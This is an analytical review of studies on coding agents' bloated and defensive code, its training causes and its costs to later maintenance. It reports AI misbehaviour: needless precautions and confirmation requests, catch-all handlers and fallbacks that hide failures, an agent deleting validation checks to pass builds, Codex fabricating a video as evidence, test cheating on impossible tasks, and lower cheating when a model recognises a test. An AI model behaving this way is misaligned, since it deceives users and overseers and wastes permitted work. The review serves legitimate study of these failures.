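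Kraishan then followed the merged changes for 90 days and found no agent with more churn per line than human contributors. Claude Code had the least, with a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, against 5.3 for humans. Dividing by lines changed makes large changes look better, however. If two pull requests each need five later commits, the one with 500 lines scores 1 and the one with 50 lines scores 10, even if the longer one is mostly padding. The raw number of follow-up commits doesn't have this problem, and by that measure Copilot's changes needed clearly fewer than human ones, while Codex's needed very slightly more.

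*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) describes an analysis by Rahman and Shihab in which later developers modified agent code less often than human code. When they did modify agent code, they were more often correcting it than adapting it to new needs, so the lower rate of edits doesn't necessarily mean that agent code has fewer problems.

### Counts of error handling in agents' code

None of this shows that the extra code is defensive. For that, somebody has to count the guards.

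The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who collected 302,579 commits that listed an AI assistant as an author, from 6,299 GitHub repositories. They ran automatic code checkers on the files before and after each commit, and attributed a problem to the AI if it appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed. The most common problem overall was broad exception handling, as in the price lookup, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of the problems in Python code.

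In one case, a Claude Code commit to ArchiveBox, a popular tool for saving web pages, added code that tried to load a data file and ignored any error. A fix followed within hours.

So agents do write many catch-all handlers, which supports Karpathy's complaint. But Liu and colleagues did not run the same analysis on human commits, so we can't compare agents with human programmers, who also catch exceptions too broadly. The count may also include warranted handlers.

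In the same study, however, only 9.1% of the commits introduced any detectable problem, and the AI commits removed slightly more maintainability problems (439,817) than they added (432,748). These counts cover every kind of maintainability problem, so agents may still have added more broad exception handlers than they removed.

LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports GitClear's analysis of 623 million code changes made between 2023 and 2026. Duplication rose by 81%, and moved code, which GitClear treats as a sign of refactoring and reuse, fell by 70%. Error masking rose by 47%. GitClear defines this as the density of exception handlers, unfinished placeholder functions and "safe navigation" operators, which return an empty value when an object is missing instead of raising an error.

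Of these figures, only this one tracks defensive code over time, and it is consistent with programmers' complaints. But it comes from a vendor's before-and-after comparison with no control group, and that kind of comparison would have misled Awan. The measure may also include warranted handlers.

The 47% rise is hard to attribute to AI alone. According to LeadDev, AI-assisted commits make up a quarter of the total. If all commits were the same size and the other three quarters had stayed at the old density, the AI-assisted quarter would need 2.9 times that density to produce the overall rise. That is possible, but many unlabelled commits may also contain AI code, or programming habits may have changed for other reasons.

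Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,882 pull requests from five agents and found that error-handling code was the least tested part, with up to 81.0% of it unexecuted in Python and up to 86.0% in Java. This study also lacks a human comparison, and failure paths are hard for anyone to test. Even so, the low coverage means that a passing test suite is weak evidence that an agent's handlers are correct.

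### A controlled test of unneeded precautions

Counting handlers doesn't show whether each one was necessary. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 200 pairs of tasks, built from 50 real repositories, for which it is known whether a precaution is needed. The two versions of a task are identical except for one fact, which in one version makes the precaution unnecessary. For example, the code may show that calls run one at a time, so a guard against two simultaneous writes has no purpose. The fact appears as a plain statement or as part of the code, never as an instruction to leave out the precaution.

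Luo and colleagues ran eight models, four in Claude Code and four in Codex, for 9,600 runs in total. Another AI agent judged whether each run contained an unneeded precaution, and it agreed with human labels on 96.5% of a test sample. When the fact that made a precaution unnecessary was present, Sonnet 4.6 still took one in 11.2% of runs and Opus 5 in 58.7%. The other six models fell between 17.7% and 25.5%. Of the runs with an unneeded precaution, 92.7% passed the tests, so checking only test results would have missed nearly all of them.

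These precautions include much besides defensive code, such as making backups nobody needed, repeating tests that another system would run anyway, and asking users to confirm decisions they had already made. The closest match to needless guards is the group of tasks in which the failure could not happen. In those tasks, agents took the precaution in 39.2% of runs without evidence that the failure was impossible and in 30.2% of runs with it, a reduction of less than a quarter.

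The rates don't carry over to ordinary work, because Luo and colleagues built the tasks around situations in which agents had already overdone their precautions in real sessions. They also didn't ask programmers to do the same tasks, and a cautious human might add the same precautions. Still, experienced developers reviewed working solutions without being told which ones the judge had flagged. They would have accepted 38% of those with unneeded precautions without changes, against 78% of the others.

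### How firmly each claim stands

The claim that teams with agents produce more lines of code is well supported. Chen and Stratton's comparison is large and has a control group, and in it, finished work increased less than lines of code did. Agents also write more code than a task needs when they extend their own programs for many rounds without review, at least for the models tested in SlopCodeBench, where the clearest excess was copied code. In open-source projects with human reviewers, most agents' changes were only modestly longer than human ones, and the agents and humans may have worked on different tasks.

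It is plausible, but much less certain, that the extra code is specifically defensive. Agents write many broad exception handlers, and ParanoiaEval shows that they often guard against failures that the code they can see rules out. But none of these studies compared the density of error masking in human and agent code for the same tasks, so the size of any difference is unknown. It probably also depends heavily on the model, given the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5. An operator would learn more from counting the handlers in their own agent's commits than from the published averages.

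The evidence that this extra code harms later work is the weakest of the three. Reviewers request more changes at companies that adopt agents, but they may do so because the code is wrong rather than because it is bloated. In Kraishan's data, agents' merged changes needed no more follow-up per line than human ones, but this was measured over only 90 days. Measuring the harm requires giving agents or people later tasks in the bloated code.

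## Why agents add guards and patches instead of repairing causes

Programmers and researchers have proposed several explanations for bloated and defensive code, and an operator's best response depends on which is right. An agent that writes a second date parser because it never found the first may need better search tools, but a model that learnt during training to swallow exceptions will probably keep doing so whatever tools it has. Most of the explanations are plausible, but the evidence is thin, and much of it comes from programmers' accounts of their own experience.

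### Rewards that punish crashes but not silent errors

The most common explanation is that models are trained with reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests. A crash fails every test that reaches it, while a swallowed error, like the one in the price lookup, fails only the tests that check the missing value. Goedecke, in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, suggests that code with fallbacks succeeds more often in training, so models learn to include them. Goedecke calls this a "best guess" and says the habit might come from hidden instructions that companies give their agents.

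A small model shows how this could work. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real training run. Suppose an agent can respond to a failing test in two ways:

- add a guard that hides the failure, which passes the tests with probability 0.85
- repair the root cause, which passes with probability 0.70

The repair passes less often than the guard because the agent has to find the cause and may break something else. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the expected reward is 0.85 for the guard and 0.70 for the repair, so training on this reward pushes the model towards guards.

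Even a model that starts with no preference would come to favor guards. If it tries each approach 100 times, 85 guards and 70 repairs pass, so guards make up 85 ÷ 155, or 55%, of the successes. Suppose each round of training makes the model use each approach in proportion to its share of that round's successes. Each round then multiplies the odds of a guard by 0.85 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.21. After five rounds the model writes guards 73% of the time, and after ten rounds 87%.

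Better tests would weaken this preference. If the developer adds tests that catch a share d of the guards that would otherwise pass, guards pass with probability 0.85 × (1 − d). This falls below the 0.70 pass rate for repairs once d exceeds 0.18, so tests that catch only a fifth of these guards are enough to make repair the better strategy. For harder bugs, where a repair might pass only 40% of the time, the tests would have to catch 53% of them.

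The argument depends on guards passing more often than repairs, which will vary with the test suite.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run at LinkedIn in which a model was trained to fix projects that failed to build, meaning that the code failed an automatic process of compiling and checking. In the full system, a fix counted as a success only if the build succeeded and a second language model approved the change, partly to make sure that the agent hadn't reduced test coverage. The full system was too expensive to use for training, so the researchers used a simplified version that rewarded the model for a successful build without the second model's approval, and they checked some results by hand.

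After 1,000 training steps, the success rate on test problems rose from 17% to 24%. The trained agent relied heavily on upgrading dependencies (the outside libraries a project uses) and rebuilding. Since 81% of the errors in the data involved dependencies, many of these upgrades were probably real repairs. When Zhu and colleagues extended training to 3,000 steps, the success rate jumped to 65% because the agent was removing validation code.

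This agent deleted checks instead of adding them, which fits the general argument because training reinforced whatever made the build pass. An agent can get a passing build by deleting a check that causes the failure or by catching an exception that causes a crash. A pass-only reward can therefore lead an agent to either remove defensive code or add it, depending on the kind of failure.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to exploit flaws in their tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and a sibling model trained with reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this suggestive because it covers only one family of models. The benchmark also counted exploits rather than needless guards.

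In ParanoiaEval, Opus 5 took unneeded precautions far more often than Sonnet 4.6 did on the same tasks. Neither model could remember earlier sessions, and both could read the same code, so most of the difference must come from the models themselves. This also suggests that training is a cause, though not which part of training.

### Fallbacks that make a failed approach look successful

Goedecke gives the example of building a program with Codex to group a wiki's pages by topic. A sensible way to do this is the Louvain method, an algorithm that finds clusters in a network. According to Goedecke, an agent given such a task will usually also add a simpler fallback, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, in case the first method fails. If the Louvain code has a bug, the program still produces groups, and the user may not realise that they came from the fallback.

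Goedecke describes the same habit in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. If a program queries an AI model, the agents add a canned reply for when the query fails. If they write a spam detector, they add a basic keyword check as a fallback. Goedecke finds this most frustrating in prototypes, because programmers testing a new idea tend to judge it by the output without reading every line, so a fallback can ruin the experiment. In production code, programmers can remove the fallbacks before submitting the change.

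The agent has the same problem as the programmer, because it also uses the program's output to decide what to do next. If the user complains that the wiki groups make no sense, the agent may adjust the Louvain settings, which changes nothing because that code never finishes. It may then patch the output of the alphabetical method, as it might patch the zero invoice total.

This explains why a bad fallback survives and attracts further patches, but not why the agent wrote it. Goedecke's guess about training is a possible explanation for that. The post is good evidence that the pattern exists, but weak evidence of how common it is, because it gives no counts.

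An agent can also fabricate evidence that it has succeeded. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, a programmer describes asking Codex in mid-2025 to find the commit that introduced a user interface bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible commit and supplied a convincing video of the feature working before that commit and failing after it. The programmer then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and discovered that Codex had recorded the video in an artificial browser environment designed to show that result.

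### Existing code that the agent doesn't find

Some duplication probably occurs simply because agents don't find the code they could reuse. They usually look for helper functions by searching the codebase for likely words. Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, argues that these searches have low recall, meaning that they miss much of the relevant code, and that recall gets worse as the codebase grows. An agent that misses the existing date parser writes another one, which enlarges the codebase and makes the next search harder. Agents also can't see one another's sessions, so two agents working in parallel may write the same helper.

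Duplicated code can also lead to patches. Suppose a program has three copies of a date parser, all with the same bug, and an agent's search has an independent 80% chance of finding each copy. The agent finds all three only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Otherwise the bug remains in at least one copy, and an agent that later encounters the bad dates may guard against them without tracing them back to the parser.

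Zechner is an experienced developer, but the post contains no measurements of recall, and Zechner calls its observations about declining software quality anecdotal. Zechner also thinks that giving the agent a better search tool makes little difference, which would be fairly easy to test.

SpecBench provides some indirect support. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test scores rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. They think this happens because the connections between features multiply faster than the visible tests do, so an agent can write separate, locally correct code for each feature without building the structure the features should share. Letting the agents work longer didn't reliably close the gap. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra rounds may add fixes for individual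 features without improving the shared code.

However, length explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. A failed hidden test also doesn't show that the agent missed existing code, because the agent may have seen the code but not understood how to extend it.

Poor search also doesn't explain why agents copy code they have just read. The agent that built SlopCodeBench's circuit simulator had almost certainly seen the number-reading function it copied. A more likely reason is that changing a shared function can break the code that already uses it. Adding a slightly different copy avoids that risk, which suits an agent trying to pass the current tests, but it leaves two functions to maintain.

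This habit hasn't gone away. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to one of its newest models, includes advice for users whose coding agent repeats existing code instead of merging it.

### Guards that an agent has no reason to delete

Chesterton's fence is the principle that nobody should remove a fence without knowing why someone put it there. *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, a short opinion post, argues that coding agents follow this principle but have no memory of earlier sessions, so they rarely know why any code exists. In one example, a user tries to replace a feature added the day before, and the agent writes a "legacy" fallback to keep the old version working.

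The next agent finds that fallback, assumes that it matters and preserves it. After many sessions, the code has to satisfy many restrictions that nobody wanted, and working out which ones are necessary takes enormous effort. According to the post, large organisations have a similar problem when staff leave, but the code builds up more slowly. Zechner adds that human programmers usually find messy code painful to work in and eventually clean it up, whereas someone who delegates everything to agents may not notice the mess until it is very large.

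The illustrative model can include deletion. Suppose an agent comes across a guard with no explanation. Deleting it earns no extra reward, and 5% of the time it breaks a test. If the agent's other work passes with probability p, then

expected reward if it leaves the guard = p

expected reward if it deletes the guard = 0.95 × p

The difference is small for one guard but adds up over many. If an agent deletes ten guards, each with an independent 5% risk of breaking a test, it has about a 40% chance of breaking at least one. When the reward depends only on passing tests, the agent does best to leave all ten in place.

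Some of those test failures expose a bug, as when deleting the handler around the price lookup reveals the misspelt table name. Others occur because the guard was necessary, and the agent should put it back. The test result looks the same in both cases, and putting the guard back is the quickest way to make the test pass.

How many guards build up depends on how often someone removes them. Suppose each session adds an average of a new guards and removes a share r of the existing ones. The total stops growing when additions equal removals:

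number of guards = a ÷ r

If the agent adds one guard every two sessions and removes 10% of the existing guards per session, the total levels off at 0.5 ÷ 0.10, or 5 guards. With 1% removal, it levels off at 50. With no removal, the total keeps growing even if the agent adds guards only occasionally. Programs also tend to grow in genetic programming, in which a computer mutates programs and keeps the best-scoring ones.

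Nobody has tested the memory explanation directly. The agents in SlopCodeBench started each checkpoint without their earlier conversations and left old duplicates in place, which fits the explanation, but Orlanski and colleagues didn't run a version with memory for comparison. Agents did clean up code in the GitHub commits that Liu and colleagues studied, though their users may have asked them to.

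Missing information probably explains only part of the problem. When ParanoiaEval gave agents evidence that a failure could not happen, the share of runs with a precaution against it fell by less than a quarter. The tasks tested new precautions rather than old guards, but the result suggests that agents would keep many guards they could delete even if they knew why each one existed.

### Length bias in reinforcement learning

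Training may also favour long answers in general. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on the quality of AI-written code, describes two ways this could happen.

One explanation involves training on human preferences. Developers usually train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the main model to score well with it. Singhal and colleagues, whom Kadam cites, found that scores improved largely because answers got longer.

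The other involves GRPO, a common algorithm for training on automatically checked answers, which Zhu and colleagues also used. GRPO samples several answers to the same problem and scores each relative to the group. The original version then divides each answer's score evenly among its tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If two wrong answers both score −1, each token receives a penalty of 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer but only 0.00025 in a 4,000-token one. Training therefore discourages long failures less than short ones. For correct answers, the same division favours short ones, so the effect on code that passes its tests is much less clear.

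Kadam considers both mechanisms plausible causes of verbosity but notes that no study links either one to code quality. Kadam also knows of no direct measurement of whether long reasoning leads to long code. An agent's output includes reasoning and tool requests as well as code, so an agent might write 20,000 tokens and change two lines.

Length bias is, for now, the weakest of these explanations. Research that Kadam cites found that models' code tends to be "shorter yet more complicated" than the reference solutions to the same problems, which is some evidence against it. Length bias also wouldn't explain why the extra code consists of guards, since long comments or extra features would add length just as well.

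### How often agents game tests

Hiding an exception to pass a test is a mild form of proxy gaming. Researchers have mostly measured more blatant forms, which are easier to identify. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes programming tasks so that the tests contradict the specification. An honest solution can't pass, so any pass means the agent took a shortcut. *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a function whose tests require it to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. GPT-5 had the highest cheating rate in the original experiments, at 76%.

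*aleval do language models lie about reward hacking* reports how often newer models passed 103 of these tasks:

| Model | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1.9% |

The models had up to five attempts and saw an error message after each failure. The post warns that this loop may itself lead a model to alter the tests, because nothing else makes the errors stop. Agents work in a similar loop in ordinary use, although their tests are usually possible to pass.

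The rates also depend heavily on the problems, so a model's cheating rate on one set is a poor guide to what it will do on another. Opus 4.6 passed only 3.9% of the tasks in the table. But *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% of a different set of impossible coding problems that Anthropic used, and that Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them.

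Models released since then seem to cheat less often, at least on tests designed to catch them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports cheating rates of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of honeypots, tasks that contain a tempting shortcut. But when peralice added a line to one task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The newest model may therefore behave better when it recognises a test, so benchmarks may understate how often it cheats in real work. peralice describes these results as very tentative.

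According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the new model earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of training episodes on a large family of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts to cheat were far more common, at roughly 20% to 28% of episodes on a shared set of tasks.

These figures cover only attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. They show that training rarely rewards this kind of cheating, but they don't measure how often it rewards error masking, such as returning a price of 0 when the database fails.

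Anthropic also found that models often think about how their work will be graded. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model's written output referred to a grader in most long coding episodes, even when the prompt hadn't mentioned one. Anthropic doesn't believe most of these cases involved gaming, but an agent that is thinking about the grader may pay less attention to qualities the grader doesn't measure. *Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's gaming depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and on whether partial success earned points, so it isn't just a habit.

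### How much bloat test gaming could explain

Only some kinds of gaming make code longer. A lookup table of expected answers can add thousands of lines, as in SpecBench's fake compiler. *Countdown-Code* looks for a smaller version, in which a model copies specific values from the visible tests into its solution. Each handler that hides an exception adds a few lines.

Other kinds of cheating add no code or remove it, as the LinkedIn agent did. Cursor, the code editor company, compared several models' scores on an ordinary and a stricter version of a coding benchmark. Opus 4.8's score fell from 91.2% to 82.0% on the stricter version, and Cursor attributes gaps like this to agents having access to known fixes. Copying a maintainer's fix is cheating, but the resulting code may be tidy.

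SlopCodeBench shows that agents' code can become bloated even when they can't fit it to the grading tests during a session. Its agents never saw those tests, yet their code still degraded. At most, they could have fitted it to the few examples in the specifications or to tests they wrote themselves.

Training could still explain some of it. A model that learnt to write fallbacks because they helped it pass tests would probably keep writing them when there are no tests to pass. SlopCodeBench can't distinguish this from a habit learnt from human code.

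Much of the degradation may have happened simply because the benchmark gave the agents no reason to keep their code tidy. *Agentic test processes* argues more generally that when agents submit hundreds or thousands of changes a day to a project, "everything that's not constrained from degrading will rapidly degrade".

In ordinary projects, where agents can see the tests, gaming the tests probably explains a larger share of the error masking than of the duplication. A failing test gives an agent a direct reason to hide an exception, but rarely a reason to write a second date parser. The size of that share is unknown, but an operator could estimate it by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without visible tests and comparing the number of error-masking handlers. This would measure only the effect of seeing the tests. To measure the effect of training, a developer would have to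 train two copies of a model with rewards that differ only in whether the tests check how the code behaves when something fails.

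## What the extra code costs later work

One way to measure how the extra code affects later work is to give an agent the same task twice, once in code that an agent wrote and once in code that people wrote. Two research groups did this in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, agents failed more often when they built on agent-written code, even though that code had passed its tests. In the other, agent-written code that had passed its earlier tests was as good a starting point as the developers' own code.

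### The same task on agent-written and human-written code

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a method called CodeThread to turn an ordinary benchmark task into two steps. They take a real project with an open issue, delete the bodies of a few functions, and have an agent rewrite them from a description that a language model generated from the original code. They use the rewrite only if it passes every test the original code passed and doesn't already resolve the issue. An agent then tries to resolve the issue twice, once starting from the human code and once from the rewrite, and both attempts are graded with the same tests.

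The experiment covered four models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5) and four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the agent resolved fewer issues when it started from agent-written code. The largest fall was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with long edits that span several files. GPT-5's resolution rate fell by 12.5 points on another benchmark, but that comparison had only 16 tasks, so the fall is a difference of two tasks.

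The average fall was 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring. The average across all types, weighted by number of tasks, was about 5.5 points.

The agent had only one attempt at each version of the code, and agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In the 454 cases where the two outcomes differed, the agent succeeded on the human code in 64% and on the agent code in 36%. Chance probably explains many of these differences, but chance alone would produce a roughly even split.

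Nobody asked a programmer to rewrite the functions from the same description, and repeated runs wouldn't fix that weakness in the design. The human code is the original, and the project's developers wrote the tests for the issue with that code in front of them. A person who had to rebuild a function from a summary might also miss some of its behaviour, so part of the gap may come from rewriting the code rather than from having an agent write it.

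### Changes to input checks and error handling

To explain the gap, Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 405 of the cases in which the two attempts had different outcomes. The regression estimates how each feature of the code changes the odds that the agent succeeded only on the human version. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference.

| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
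|---|---|---|
| Extra cyclomatic complexity in the agent's rewrite | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Extra cognitive complexity in the rewrite | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| Extra lines in the rewrite | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Altered input checks or error handling in the rewrite | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
| Extra lines after the later change | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 |

Suppose that when no checks or error handling were altered, there is a 60% chance (odds of 3 to 2) that the human version is the one that succeeded. An odds ratio of 1.83 raises that chance to about 73%.

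The size and complexity of the rewrite had no detectable effect, although the intervals are wide enough to include a modest one. Extra lines after the later change were associated with failure on agent code, but they may be a symptom rather than a cause, since an agent struggling with a task tends to write more.

The result for checks and error handling is the best experimental evidence against needless defensive code. In one example, from a C program that manages a cluster of servers, the human version returns zero when an operation fails, so the calling function can detect the failure. The agent's version searches the error message for certain keywords and, if it finds them, prints the message and carries on. The later change left this code in place, and a test failed because of it. In a TypeScript example, the agent's rewrite added a property that disables a menu option, so clicking the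 option no longer opened a dialog box. In the later task, the agent copied the property to a new option, and all nine tests for that task failed.

But the category covers any difference in how the code treats bad input or failure, including the removal of a guard. In another example, the human function rejects two lists as arguments, while the agent's version accepts them and builds a result, and the later test expected a rejection. The odds ratio therefore measures the harm from changing a function's behaviour on bad input, whether the agent added code or left it out.

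The price lookup from earlier shows how such a change can get past the tests. Suppose the original function raises an error for a missing item and the agent's rewrite returns 0. If no existing test covers a missing item, both versions pass. Later, the agent is given the task of adding a "product not found" page. With the human code, it catches the error and shows the page. With its own code, there is no error to catch, so the shop lists the missing product as free unless the agent notices the problem.

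Altered behaviour explains only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues had a language model examine 262 cases where the agent's rewrite behaved or worked differently from the original and the later task failed only on the rewrite. The difference remained after the later change in 86% of cases, but the model traced the failing test to it in only 54 (21%). In about three quarters, the task failed for some other reason that nobody has identified.

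### Tasks that start from the agent's own history

The contrary evidence comes from *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks each, reconstructed from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempts each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Five coding systems, each run with two models, made 1,996 such pairs of attempts.

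Agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own history. The gap was 14.0 points when success also required passing the tests from earlier tasks. All ten combinations of system and model did worse on both measures.

Pan and colleagues then asked how much of this came from inherited test failures, meaning tests of earlier work that already fail in the code from which the next task starts. They divided the later tasks by whether the agent's own code had any:

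| Condition of the code the agent had left | Later tasks | Difference in new tasks solved | Difference when earlier tests must also pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| Some earlier tests fail | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| All earlier tests pass | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| All earlier tests pass, and the code doesn't already solve the new task | 619 | −1.1 | +2.7 |

Two thirds of the later tasks started with inherited failures. These tasks account for more than nine tenths of the 5.6-point gap (7.6 × 1,349 out of 5.6 × 1,996). In the last row, the difference is +2.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +6.1, so the data rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point on that measure. The positive sign probably means little, because the difference was +1.8 points on the opening task of each sequence, where both attempts start from identical code.

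Most of the inherited failures were plain errors. In 28% of cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results, and in 26%, a name or function signature didn't match the tests. Error masking could have caused some of the wrong results, but nobody counted how many.

Agents rarely repaired what they inherited. Only 1.9% of the tasks that began with a failure ended with every test passing, partly because the agents couldn't see the tests and nobody had told them about the failures. The inherited failures also hurt the new work. In a library for reading patch files, an agent wrote a function that accepts text but dropped the line endings when splitting it into lines. The next task was to make a related function accept text as well. The agent found its earlier code, copied the faulty method and failed again. When it started from the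 developers' version instead, it copied the correct method and passed.

Pan and colleagues also looked for properties of working agent code that predict trouble. How many more lines an agent had changed than the developers did not predict whether the next task would succeed or how many tokens it would take. However, the analysis of failures rests on 36 cases. The interval for the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in excess lines runs from halving the odds of failure to multiplying them by 2.7, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

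The association with complexity was somewhat clearer. Agents were more likely to solve a task they had failed on the developers' code if their own earlier change was simpler than the developers'. But this was one of 24 associations tested, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance.

### Whether the two results conflict

Inherited test failures can't explain the CodeThread gap, because Patel and colleagues discarded every rewrite that failed an existing test. Their average drop of 5.5 points should therefore be compared with the 619 SWE-Maintain tasks that had clean starting code, where there was no drop. The two results disagree, but several differences in design could explain why.

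The most important difference between the two studies is probably how much of the old code the agent replaced. In CodeThread, the agent rewrites whole functions that the later task depends on, so any behaviour the tests don't cover can change. In SWE-Maintain, the agent edits code that already works. The developers' own changes had a median of 17 lines in one file, so most of the untested behaviour would stay the same. The next task may also involve different code. Of the 200 later tasks, 55 were independent of the earlier ones, and 78 changed no file that the developers had changed before.

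The kinds of task differ too. CodeThread's largest average falls were on refactoring, which Pan and colleagues excluded when it didn't change how the program behaves. For bug fixes, CodeThread's average fall was 4.1 points, just outside the SWE-Maintain interval of −3.8 to +1.6 points for the new task alone. The results still disagree on the stricter SWE-Maintain measure, which also requires earlier tests to pass and is closer to how CodeThread graded its tasks.

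Both experiments also used only selected tasks. The clean SWE-Maintain group contains only tasks for which the agent had done its earlier work correctly. These tasks were easier: agents starting from the developers' code solved 54% of them with all earlier tests passing, compared with 24% of the rest. CodeThread kept roughly half of its 1,377 tasks for the model with the most qualifying rewrites, and fewer for the others.

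A case from SWE-Maintain shows how code can pass every earlier test and still make later ones fail. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which lacks the `xrange` function that the library used. The library's developers defined the name once for the whole file. The agent replaced it only in the function that the task exercised, and its version passed the tests for that task and the next. Code that the developers added later relied on the file-wide definition, so when the agent received an unrelated task, 8 of 10 tests failed because the name didn't exist. A limit on code size would not have caught this problem, which came from a patch that was too narrow.

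Agents' code probably hurts later agents mainly when it behaves wrongly. Wrong behaviour that existing tests catch accounts for most of the harm in SWE-Maintain, and wrong behaviour that they miss accounts for at least part of the harm in CodeThread. Neither experiment found that longer code made the next task more likely to fail.

### Messy code that behaves the same

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested the effect of messiness more directly. They used agents to make messier versions of three clean codebases, by duplicating logic, adding dead code and merging helpers into the functions that called them, and cleaner versions of three messy ones. Tests checked that both versions of each codebase behaved alike. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, without being told which version it had.

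The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code, it read 7% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. The messier code therefore took slightly more work but did not make the agent less successful. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to define cleanliness, so a finding that clean code doesn't improve success does not serve the company's interest.

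The savings varied widely. Excluding six control tasks, the agent used fewer tokens with the cleaner version on 16 tasks and more on 11. It read 11% fewer tokens on tasks that crossed several modules, but about 2% more on tasks inside a single very complex function or class.

Code size was a poor guide to how many tokens the agent used. The cleaner version of one codebase had 45,600 lines and the messier version 38,400, yet the agent read 29% fewer tokens in the cleaner one. The messier version had more than six times as much cognitive complexity per line. In another codebase, a task took 35% fewer tokens after the clean-up had broken up two functions of several hundred lines, although the files were no shorter. The agent could search for a helper by name instead of reading through a long list of cases. Splitting functions doesn't always help. In a third codebase, where the clean-up put helpers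 around a complicated function but left its core logic in place, a task took 8% more tokens.

The messy version was the project's original code in three of the six pairs. Agents instructed to make code worse produced the other three messy versions, which may not resemble what agents write when trying to do a good job. The results also cover only one model. Even so, this is the cleanest test of whether bloat does harm when the code's behaviour stays the same, and the harm was small.

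### Years of accumulation

None of these experiments lasted long enough to test most operators' worry that small flaws add up over hundreds of changes. The median SWE-Maintain project has 1,744 lines. By the third task, the agent has made two changes. If each is about as long as the developers' median of 17 lines, the agent has written roughly 2% of the code and is still working in a codebase that people wrote and organised. In SlopCodeBench, by contrast, the agent writes the whole program, and the circuit simulator described earlier passed 5,000 lines.

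Some costs might appear only at that scale. If Zechner is right that agents find less of the relevant code as a codebase grows, bloat could make their searches worse even if no single change causes the problem. A 2% share of agent code is too small to show this effect.

In the short sequences, the average gap in new tasks solved grew from 4.0 points at the second SWE-Maintain task to 7.2 at the third. Two measurements are too few to show whether the gap rises steadily, accelerates or levels off. With the best combination of system and model, only 24% of sequences passed all their tests through all three tasks. CodeThread stops after one later task, but most of the altered behaviour remained after that task, so it could affect others.

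The best longer-term evidence comes from a study of real projects that adopted Cursor. It found that growing complexity and code-checker warnings led to slower development later, as reported in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026). That fits the worry about accumulation, though such projects differ in many ways that are hard to control for, and the study covered months rather than years.

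### Costs to human maintainers

Bloat may be harder on people than on agents, since an agent can read 5,000 lines in seconds, while a person would find that slow and tedious. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is the only randomised trial on this question. Some developers first added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Then 75 other developers, nearly all professionals, each extended one of the resulting versions by hand without knowing who had written it.

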